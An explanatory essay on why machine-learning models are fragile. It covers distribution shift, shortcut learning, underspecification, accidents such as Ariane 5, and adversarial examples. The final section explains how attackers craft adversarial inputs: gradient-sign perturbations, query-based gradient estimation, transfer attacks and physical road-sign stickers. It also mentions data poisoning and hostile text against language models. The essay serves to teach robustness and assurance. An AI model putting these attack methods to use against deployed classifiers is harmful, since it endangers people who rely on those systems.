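# The fragility of machine-learning algorithms and how to harden their development across countries

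## What does it mean to call an algorithm fragile?

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Translation services, medical image readers and the vision systems of driverless cars all work this way. Such a program is fragile, or brittle, if its performance drops sharply after a change in inputs or conditions that it should be able to handle. Robustness, the opposite, means that performance stays within a stated tolerance under a stated range of changes.

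In *Fragility and Intelligibility of Deep Learning for Libraries*, Lesk gives a small example of fragility that he found by accident. In 2018 France's digital minister told the National Assembly that the civil service could not use any algorithm that cannot be explained: "Aucun algorithme non explicable ne pourra être utilisé." In October 2019 Lesk put the sentence into Google Translate and got "No algorithm that can not be explained can not be used", which reverses the meaning. When he left off the final full stop, the translation became "No non-explainable algorithm can be used", which is clumsy but right. By November 2020 the service gave the same correct translation either way. Lesk was objecting to this sensitivity, not to the poor English, because the full stop carries no information about who may use what.

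### What a test score measures

To build a translator, developers collect many French sentences paired with their English translations. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training algorithm runs the French sentences through the function, measures how wrong each output is (the "loss"), and adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss. If "camion" is usually paired with "truck", the model learns to produce "truck", even for British readers, who would want "lorry".

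A model with a low loss on its training examples may still do badly on new ones, because a large enough model can fit the accidents and noise in its data, which is called overfitting. Developers therefore split their data at random into three parts, as Freiesleben and Grote (2023) describe in *Beyond generalization*. They use the training data to set the model's parameters, and the validation data to choose between versions of the model and settings of the training algorithm. They hold back the test data until the end, then use the error on them to estimate the error on new examples. Once deployed, the model receives live data, which often nobody has checked.

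Test results reliably estimate a model's error rate on new examples only if those examples resemble the data already collected. Those data come from a distribution *P*, which describes how often each combination of input and correct answer occurs. Because the split is random, the test data come from *P* too. Suppose a model gets 5% of 10,000 test images wrong. The standard error of that figure is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points, so the developers know the error rate on *P* quite precisely. Ten million images collected the same way would make the estimate more precise, but the developers still wouldn't know the error rate on images from a different camera. Checking statistically that future data resemble past data takes vast amounts of data when each input has thousands of dimensions, so in practice, Freiesleben and Grote note, developers mostly justify the assumption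 by their knowledge of the field. Sometimes using the model breaks the assumption, as when loan applicants work out which small transactions raise a credit score.

### Robust in what respect, and to what?

In everyday speech a coffee machine is robust, full stop. Freiesleben and Grote argue that for machine learning the word needs four things filled in: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain of changes to the modifier, and a tolerance. In symbols, the target *T* is robust to the modifier *M* if

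$$d(T,\; T \mid do(M=m)) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \in D$$

Here *do(M = m)* means setting the modifier to the value *m*, *D* is the domain, *d* measures how far the target moves, and α is the tolerance. In Lesk's case the target is the meaning of the English sentence, the modifier is the punctuation, and the domain has two members (full stop or none). Any reversal of meaning exceeds a sensible tolerance.

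Calling a system robust without saying what must stay stable, and under which changes, causes real trouble. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a study of the robustness rules in the European Union's AI Act, points to a technical report adopted as a European standard that describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No system could meet that. The paper asks instead for "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The quantity to protect depends on the use. For a filter that selects videos safe for children, it is the share of approved videos that are harmless, even if the filter rejects some good ones. A shop looking for thieves may prefer to catch most of them and accept false alarms. The acceptable drop in performance also varies. Freiesleben and Grote would allow a much smaller drop in a tool that supports clinical decisions than in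 one that spots emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

Researchers mostly work with two formal versions. Both start from the ordinary expected loss of a model *f*, where *L* is the loss on one example:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(f(x),y)]$$

The version for distribution shift replaces *P* with the distribution *Q* that the model meets in use:

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[L(f(x),y)]$$

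A model is robust in this sense if *R*<sub>Q</sub> exceeds *R*<sub>P</sub> by no more than the tolerance, for every *Q* in some stated range. (What kinds of *Q* arise in practice is a large subject of its own.) The adversarial version keeps *P* but lets an opponent replace each input *x* with the worst input *x′* within a distance ε:

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le \varepsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

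If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then 1 − *R*<sub>ε</sub> is the robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still gets right under attack. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) lists three common ways to define the distance: the number of changed elements (such as pixels), the straight-line distance, and the largest change to any single element.

A model can do well by one of these measures and badly by the other. Suppose a model calls a patient ill when a blood reading exceeds 50. At the hospital that supplied the data, 900 of 1,000 patients are healthy and all read 48, while 100 are ill and all read 52, so the test error is zero. At a second hospital, half the patients are ill, with the same two readings, and the error under this *Q* is still zero. But if someone can alter each reading by up to 3 units, they can move the healthy patients to 51 and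 the ill ones to 49, and the model is then wrong about all 1,000 patients at the first hospital.

A model can also withstand small alterations but fail when the equipment changes. Suppose healthy patients have readings of 30 and ill patients 70. No alteration of 3 units changes the model's answer, so its robust accuracy is 100%. If the hospital then buys a new analyser that reads 25 units high, every healthy patient gets a reading of 55, and the model calls all of them ill. It is wrong about 900 patients out of 1,000. A buyer therefore learns very little from a claim that a model "is robust" unless the seller names the changes it is robust to.

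### Errors, bias and bugs

*Machine Learning Testing* defines robustness as the difference between a system's correctness before and after a disturbance, so a system can have a high error rate without being fragile. A service that garbles one sentence in twenty both in testing and in use is mediocre but perfectly robust. A program that flips a coin also gets an excellent score by this measure, so robustness is only worth having if the system already performs decently.

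Bias is also different from fragility. A lending model that consistently charges one group more than the group's repayment record justifies, across years and branches, would be unfair but stable. The two problems overlap when the training data include few people from a group, because developers then have little evidence about how the model treats that group.

In an ordinary software bug, the code departs from what its author intended, and a programmer who finds the faulty line can rewrite it. The code behind Lesk's translation may well have run as Google's engineers wrote it. The fault was somewhere in the learned parameters, and there is unlikely to be a single parameter for full stops that an engineer could correct. The usual methods of finding bugs work poorly on learned models for the same reason. Lesk lists the rules of software testing: covering the full range of expected input, exercising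 every important path through the program, and retesting past failures. But nobody has a list of everything a person might say to a speech recogniser, and the buyer of a closed commercial model cannot see the paths through it.

### Tarraf's argument

In *Our Future Lies in Making AI Robust and Verifiable* (2019), Danielle Tarraf urged developers everywhere to change how they work. Tarraf, who specialises in control theory (the mathematics of steering machines by feedback), was then at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. She wrote the paper in response to a call for ideas from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Her argument has four steps.

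Tarraf's evidence that machine-learning algorithms are fragile comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose to fool a model. Such alterations have led classifiers to label a turtle as a rifle and to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The same altered input often fools many different models, and text and malware classifiers can be fooled too, so she treats the examples as signs of a general weakness. That weakness can kill people when a classifier's output feeds into the steering and braking controls of a car or an aircraft.

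Verification is inadequate. She uses the term to mean showing, by proof or systematic testing, that a system will do what its designers want. The tools scale poorly even for conventional control systems, and she calls verification of deep learning "completely unchartered territory".

One spectacular failure, or a chain of them, might halt the adoption of AI and public support for it. She rates this as "quite likely" if nothing changes, and compares it to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

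So development practice must change, because "we cannot trust what we cannot verify". Tarraf wants machine-learning researchers to work with control theorists, information theorists and specialists in robust optimisation. She asks for investment in verification research and testing facilities. She also wants government, especially the Department of Defense, to lead in setting and meeting standards.

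The evidence for fragility is real but narrow. Adversarial examples show a high worst-case loss, but as the blood test shows, that does not determine how well a model performs when nobody is attacking it. Tarraf's definition also has a gap, since she calls a system robust if small changes in the input do not lead to large changes in the output, which leaves out large but foreseeable changes such as snow. Calling verification "unchartered" was a bit strong even in 2019, because researchers had already proved some properties of small neural networks. But the underlying worry has lasted, and *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) still starts from the position that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for systems that pose significant risks. The forecast of a halt is the weakest step in the argument because Tarraf supports it with an analogy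 and no estimate.

As first published, the article warned of disaster "unless the United States takes critical steps" and called "U.S. algorithms" fragile. A correction attributed this wording to the managing editor's error and changed "the United States" to "the global community" and "U.S. algorithms" to "algorithms", because Tarraf had wanted to stress that the problem is global. But the proposals still call for a "whole-of-nation approach" and continued US leadership, and they include no mechanism for countries to act together.

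### A rocket plane, a rocket and an airliner

Tarraf supports her case with three accidents, only one of which involved a system that adapts. She uses "AI" broadly enough to include conventional control systems, and readers who miss this will mistake the accidents for failures of machine learning.

The X-15 was an experimental rocket plane that broke up in November 1967, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Its controller compared the rotation the pilot had asked for with the rotation the aircraft achieved, and adjusted its gain, the strength of its corrections, in flight. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the rule, which raised the gain until the system was about to oscillate, then kept the oscillation below a preset size. The controller adapted, but engineers wrote the rule and used no training data.

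*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, traces the start of the trouble to a motor-driven probe on the wingtip, not to the controller. The probe was on its first high-altitude flight, and managers had not required environmental tests of it because they did not class it as critical to flight. One minute after launch, its motor began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams went into a spin and came out of it into an inverted dive. The controller then drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate until the aircraft broke apart. It had a known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain, yet NASA could still report high reliability over its 65 flights. Tarraf's description of the crash as "partly" due to the controller is fair.

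The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight in June 1996 because of a fault in ordinary code. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that the unit measuring the rocket's position and motion ran software carried over from Ariane 4. One routine, which served no purpose after lift-off, converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 picks up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 did, so the number grew too large and the unit shut itself down. Its backup, running identical software, had done the same a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

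Engineers had examined this kind of conversion, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed the values were physically limited or had a wide safety margin, which had been true on Ariane 4. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on it. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault.

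The Boeing 737 MAX fits less well, partly because its MCAS software did not learn from data. The software pushed the nose down in response to a single sensor, and Fortune (2020) reported that this sensor failed in both of the crashes that together killed 346 people. A failed sensor is also not an unusual condition. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged that the result could be catastrophic. Reuters reported that an international panel of regulators later found that the papers Boeing submitted for certification did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". The aftermath is also some evidence against Tarraf's forecast of a halt, since by September 2020 US regulators had tentatively approved a set of design changes and the plane was months from returning to service.

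The X-15 and Ariane 5 cases show that a good record covers only the conditions in which it was earned. That lesson applies to learned models too, though these cases are not evidence of how fragile such models are. Dozens of flights had not tested the X-15's controller alongside an arcing motor, and years of service on Ariane 4 had not tested a routine on a faster trajectory. The Inquiry Board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its limits. For the Ariane unit, that could have been one line giving the largest value the conversion would accept. An image classifier has limits too, but its developers have no comparable way to specify which photographs fall within them.

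## Why do models fail when the world differs from their training data?

A test score holds for data that follow the training distribution *P*. How a model fails on other data depends on which part of *P* has changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out the two ways to split the joint distribution of inputs *x* and correct answers *y*:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

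*P(x)* is how often each input occurs, and *P(y | x)*, which most models estimate, is the probability of each answer given that input. *P(y)* is how common each answer is, and *P(x | y)* is how often each input occurs among cases with that answer.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

In covariate shift, *P(x)* changes and *P(y | x)* stays the same. Suppose a car's braking distance in feet is the square of its speed in miles per hour, divided by 20. Someone measures it at 20 and 30 mph, gets 20 and 45 feet, and draws a straight line through the two points. At 25 mph the line is off by about one foot. At 70 mph it gives 145 feet, but the car needs 245. The physics is the same at every speed, but the line is accurate only near the speeds that were measured. A neural network has the same problem with thousands of inputs instead of one.

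In label shift, *P(y)* changes and *P(x | y)* stays the same. A larger share of the people who call a doctor have flu in January than in June, but flu causes the same fever and cough in both months. A symptom checker that has learned the yearly average will underestimate the probability of flu in January and overestimate it in June.

In concept shift, the link between input and answer changes, so neither *P(y | x)* nor *P(x | y)* stays the same. Until the spring of 2020, a burst of online orders on a card previously used only in shops was a fair sign of theft, but during the pandemic it often meant that the owner was stuck at home. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed fraud detection among the systems that the pandemic disrupted. According to *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, COVID also changed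 the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis at one US hospital. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while true cases fell, and the hospital had to withdraw the algorithm.

The kind of shift depends partly on which inputs the model receives. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* points out that a model trained to predict COVID deaths before vaccination would overestimate the risk afterwards. If the model has no field for vaccination, this is concept shift, because a 70-year-old with the same symptoms now has a lower risk. If it has the field, the shift is in the inputs, because the field used to read "no" for everybody and the model had no vaccinated patients to learn from.

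Developers can't always tell which kind of shift has occurred. If a clinic starts to get more patients with high blood readings, more of its patients may be ill, in which case the model's probabilities are now too low (label shift). Or the clinic may have begun to test older people, whose risk at any given reading is the same as before, in which case the probabilities are fine (covariate shift). Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot separate the two, so somebody has to know what happened at the clinic. Both shifts can also happen at once, and *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (2026) analyses that case.

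### The same model at a different prevalence

The effect of label shift can be worked out by hand. For example, a screening model with a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90 of every 100 ill people) and a specificity of 95% (it clears 95 of every 100 healthy people) might be used on 10,000 people.

| | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
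| Healthy people | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 900 / 1,350 = 67% | 90 / 585 = 15% |

The model is the same in both columns, but a doctor who learned to trust its alarms at the higher prevalence would be wrong more than four times out of five at the lower one. *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension*, a review of models for high blood pressure in the lungs, calls this the "prevalence trap". Developers often validate such models on artificially balanced data, but hospitals then want to use them to screen populations in which fewer than 1% have the condition.

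Bayes' rule gives the repair. If the prevalence moves from π to π′, the odds that a patient is ill change by a fixed factor:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

At 10% prevalence, the odds that an alarm is correct are 2 to 1. Lowering prevalence to 1% multiplies those odds by (1/99)/(1/9), or 1/11, so they become 2 to 11, which is the 15% probability in the table.

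In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested a correction of this type on 30 medical image tasks. They trained a network for each task, then drew test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Without the correction, calibration (the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) got worse as the imbalance grew, and decision thresholds that suited the development data no longer worked well. With the correction, the calibration error stayed close to zero, and the error rate on the two-class tasks fell by a quarter on average. The method requires an estimate of the new prevalence but no newly labelled images. Even so, only one of 53 papers that had used the same datasets mentioned recalibration.

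Because Godau and colleagues drew the shifted test sets from the same image collections, *P(x | y)* stayed fixed. A real hospital may differ in its scanner as well as its prevalence, and Godau and colleagues still recommend validation on local data. The usual headline measure, discrimination (AUROC), does not reveal the problem because it does not depend on prevalence. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

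### Shortcuts

A model can also do well for the wrong reason. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer indicated the shape. It had learned to classify the images by location rather than shape. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data from the training distribution but fails on other data where the intended rule would work.

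Ordinary training does not penalize such a rule, because the loss depends only on the network's output, not on how the network arrived at it. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, also weakens the pressure to find a better rule. The correction from each example is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the right answer. That gap is 0.5 for an untrained network that predicts 0.5, but only 0.01 once location alone has brought the prediction to 0.99, so the pressure to learn about shape is fifty times weaker.

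Suppose that hospital A, which treats very sick patients, puts a metal token in the corner of every chest X-ray, and that 900 of its 1,000 patients have pneumonia. Hospital B uses no tokens, and 50 of its 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The rule "token means pneumonia" is right for 900 patients at A and 950 at B, or 92.5% overall. A model that used only the appearance of the lungs and was right 85% of the time would make twice as many mistakes, so training favours the rule based on the token.

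Hospital C also uses tokens, but only 50 of its 1,000 patients are ill. The rule classifies all of them as ill and is right 5% of the time. Hospital D also has 50 cases but no tokens, so the rule misses every case yet is right for 95% of patients. A buyer who checked only accuracy would think it worked well.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows how a model could predict pneumonia by recognizing which hospital an X-ray came from. Of the X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 1.2% were positive for pneumonia, compared with 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for over 99.9% of the images from each, partly because of the metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave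 an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

To see whether a pneumonia model would exploit this, they assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. They then tested the models on new patients from the same two hospitals and on patients from Indiana.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
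|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital an X-ray came from predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain by about 0.09 either way, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. But the gap in performance was statistically significant in all four sets where pneumonia rates differed between the training hospitals, and negligible in the set where the rates were equal.

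Geirhos and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe the pneumonia model as predicting "without learning much about pneumonia at all". The model still scored 0.739 on the equal set, where knowing the hospital did not help it predict pneumonia. They are right that the shortcut inflated the score, and it would have been hard to remove. Painting over the token would not have been enough, because nearly three quarters of the patches in an NIH image could each identify the hospital.

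Testing a model at other hospitals doesn't catch every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Other hospitals use chest tubes too, so the model could pass a test there and still miss untreated patients in an emergency room. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that COVID detectors relied on such confounding factors, and also concluded that external data alone cannot rule this out.

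### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

Shortcuts like the hospital token are at least predictable. If developers retrain the pneumonia model on the same data, it will probably learn to use the token again, because this improves its score. In some cases, however, the training data don't determine which of two rules a model learns.

A model might estimate a room's temperature as *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the readings of two accurate thermometers. The thermometers always agree during training, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount because their inputs are the same, so the difference between the weights stays at its random starting value. Weights that start at 0.5 and −0.3 end at 0.9 and 0.1, while weights that start at −0.3 and 0.5 end at 0.1 and 0.9. The two models give identical estimates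 as long as the thermometers agree, so no test under those conditions can tell them apart. But if the second thermometer is moved to a draughty window, where it reads 10 degrees low, the first model's estimate will be 1 degree too low and the second's 9 degrees too low.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with the same code and data. They changed only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated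 versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about half a point apart on the ordinary photographs and eleven points apart on the pixelated ones.

A developer who trains one model gets one draw from that spread, and the ordinary test does not show which. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) tested models on images with altered pixelation, blur, contrast and brightness, and found that a good result on one kind of damage does not guarantee a good result on another. Medical models had the same weakness. When models for diabetic eye disease were tested on a type of camera absent from the training data, the seed made more difference than the ordinary test had suggested. In models that predict kidney injury from hospital records, small changes in training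 affected how much the model relied on the patient's physiology and how much it relied on signs of the hospital's routine.

### When the pipeline or the product changes the data

Sometimes the patients stay the same but the equipment or software that supplies their data to the model changes. Zech and colleagues discovered that Mount Sinai's emergency department used a different make of scanner from the wards and stored its X-rays with the colours inverted, so air looked white. They noticed only when they went through images by hand. An inverted X-ray triggers no error because it is still a valid image file. For this reason, *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* treats a new model of slide scanner as a "major change" that calls for comprehensive re-validation.

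A product can also alter the data it depends on. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like illness. Its first problem, though, was that it relied on a shortcut. *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 article in *Science*, reports that the engineers looked through 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 data points from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. With so many terms, some were bound to match by luck or because, like flu, they peak in winter. The engineers removed terms about high-school basketball, but the model remained "part flu detector, part winter detector" and missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual season.

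Google updated the model that year. Yet from August 2011 it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, and by early 2013 its figures were more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* argues that the error probably came mainly from changes to Google's own search engine. In June 2011 Google reported that it had started to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "cough". Both changes could prompt more searches about flu. If prompts double the number of flu searches per sick person, a model that assumes the old ratio will double its estimate.

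The evidence for this is circumstantial. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. But Google never published the 45 search terms the model used, so outsiders could not rerun it. A rival explanation is media panic during the 2012–13 flu season, which may have contributed but cannot account for two years of overestimates. Google ended the project in 2015.

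### Which failures would more data cure?

Collecting more data in the same way after a failure reduces overfitting, and it helps with covariate shift towards inputs that were rare in training but not absent. If one road photograph in 10,000 shows snow, a set of 100,000 has about ten snowy scenes and a set of ten million has about a thousand. But if all the photographs come from a city where it never snows, the larger set still has no snowy scenes.

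More data of the same kind does not correct label shift, because the model only learns the old prevalence more precisely. A rough estimate of the new prevalence helps more than many more images. Under concept shift, extra old data can make the problem worse. A bank that added ten more years of card records from before 2020 would have given the outdated pattern more weight.

More data of the same kind will not remove the pneumonia shortcut, because knowing the hospital really does improve predictions in the pooled X-rays. The best possible model for those data uses the shortcut, and more data will bring a model closer to that one. Zech's five datasets were all the same size, and making pneumonia equally common at each hospital removed the gap. Adding data from another hospital can even do harm. *When More is Less* (2023) divided X-rays from two hospitals into four groups, with and without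 the disease at each, and found that a model trained on both hospitals can be less accurate on its worst group than a model trained on one.

More data fixes underspecification only if some of the new examples distinguish between models that fit the existing data equally well. Another year of readings from thermometers that always agree would leave the weights a model gives them as arbitrary as before. D'Amour and Heller report a similar spread even among larger image models that were first trained on 300 million images and differed only in the random seed used in the final training stage.

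Recent CDC figures would have made Google Flu Trends more accurate, but more old search data would not have. A simple projection from CDC reports a couple of weeks old had an average error more than a third lower than Google's. Combining the two sources and regularly correcting for the model's latest mistakes cut Google's error by about half.

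## How can a tiny deliberate change defeat a model?

The failures described so far happened without anyone trying to fool the model. An attacker can search for the inputs on which the model does worst, and with image classifiers these inputs often differ only slightly from ordinary photographs.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named inputs altered slightly to fool a model "adversarial examples". They started with photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and used an optimisation program to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. AlexNet labelled a set of unrelated photographs "ostrich" after changes that a person could hardly see. The average distortion was about 0.65% of the brightness range.

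Random changes as small as the deliberate ones have almost no effect. On handwritten digits, deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) made a small network misclassify every digit. Random noise sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable to people, yet the network still labeled about half of them correctly.

### The attacker's problem

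Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. For an image *x* with correct answer *y*, the attacker looks for the list of changes δ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\,y)$$

The attacker adjusts the image to raise the loss, which training lowers by adjusting the parameters. The highest loss the attacker can reach is the maximum inside the adversarial loss *R*<sub>ε</sub>.

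A linear model shows why tiny changes work so well. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. An attacker can increase the total by raising every pixel value with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering every pixel value with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the total, so all of them together raise it by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.

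If the attacker picks the direction of each pixel's change at random, most of the contributions cancel out. The total typically moves by √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundred times less than when the attacker chooses the directions deliberately, although every pixel changes by the same amount. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it is ten for 100 pixels and nearly 400 for a colour photograph 224 pixels square.

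Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and extended it to neural networks. These are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. So Goodfellow and colleagues treated the loss as linear near each image and moved every pixel by ε in whichever direction raised it:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

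The gradient ∇<sub>x</sub>*L* gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter, and a computer can calculate it with little computation. With ε = 0.25, this single step caused an error rate of 89.4% in a type of network that misread only about 1% of unaltered digits. A quarter of the brightness range is not a tiny change, but people can still read the digits because they are essentially ink on paper. For one photograph, a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, changed the label.

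### Why do models respond to such faint patterns?

The linear account is more useful for designing attacks than for describing networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided networks into the exact regions within which they are linear and found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of them. This contradicts the account's assumption of linearity, but the attack still works.

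The arithmetic also doesn't explain why moving the total by 1 matters. It matters only when the model separates the classes by a small total, built up from faint differences in thousands of pixels. If cats typically scored +25 and dogs −25, a shift of 1 would make no difference.

Small differences across many pixels can together be excellent evidence. Suppose that, in pictures of cats, each pixel differs from grey by an average of 0.0025 in the direction of its weight, that dogs show the opposite pattern, and that every pixel also varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.1. Any single pixel is weak evidence of which animal is shown. But over 10,000 pixels with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, a cat's total averages 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.0025 = 0.25, with a standard deviation of only √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1. The total is therefore positive, and the model right, for more than 99% of cats. An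 attacker who moves every pixel by 0.01 against its weight lowers the average cat's total from 0.25 to −0.75, and the model is then wrong about almost all cats.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a pattern like this a non-robust feature. Let *g(x)* be a number computed from the image, such as the total above, and let *y* be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The feature is useful if *y·g(x)* is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed change for each image:

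$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\cdot g(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

In the example, an attacker lowers the average from 0.25 to −0.75. A shortcut such as a hospital's metal token stops working when the data come from somewhere else, but a non-robust feature may keep working on every natural photograph and fail only when somebody tampers with the image.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave each training image a new label at random, then altered the image slightly so that an existing network classified it under its new label. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on them correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

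A harsher version of the experiment addresses the possibility that the alterations had added visible information about the new label to the pictures. Ilyas and colleagues changed the labels by a fixed rule, so that, say, every dog became a cat. Any visible shapes that the new network learned would then lower its test score, but it still scored 43.7%. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, concludes that these features are useful signals that people happen to be unable to recognise.

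This is strong evidence that non-robust features exist and that networks use them, but they aren't the only cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples that another researcher built without non-robust features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. If three features share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart, a push of 1 along one direction lowers the reading on each of the other two by 0.5. An attacker can exploit this interference, which the paper finds sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two ideas. A network trained to resist attacks drops its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to pack in. The paper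 still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

### What the attacker knows and can touch

An attacker needs the model's parameters to compute the gradient directly. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but a private model may return only its outputs. The attacker can then estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and measuring how the score changes, which takes about 10,000 queries per step for an image of 10,000 pixels.

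Another option is to design the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits to fool one network, then tested them on a smaller, separately trained one. The second network got 20.3% of them wrong, while stronger random noise caused no errors. Non-robust features would explain this, since two networks that rely on the same faint pattern will both fail when someone reverses it. Ilyas and colleagues found supporting evidence when they trained five network designs on their mislabelled images. Transferred attacks most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

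Attackers also differ in what they can change. In many studies, they can set every pixel of a digital image. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign needs a pattern that survives printing and works from many distances and angles. An attacker who can add to the training data can build in a weakness before the model is finished. Hostile text can also change the behaviour of language models.

### Stickers on road signs

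Tarraf cited a misread stop sign, and researchers have separately tested whether such tricks work on the cars people buy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) showed that printed signs could consistently fool one commercial system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four recent cars from best-selling brands in the United States.

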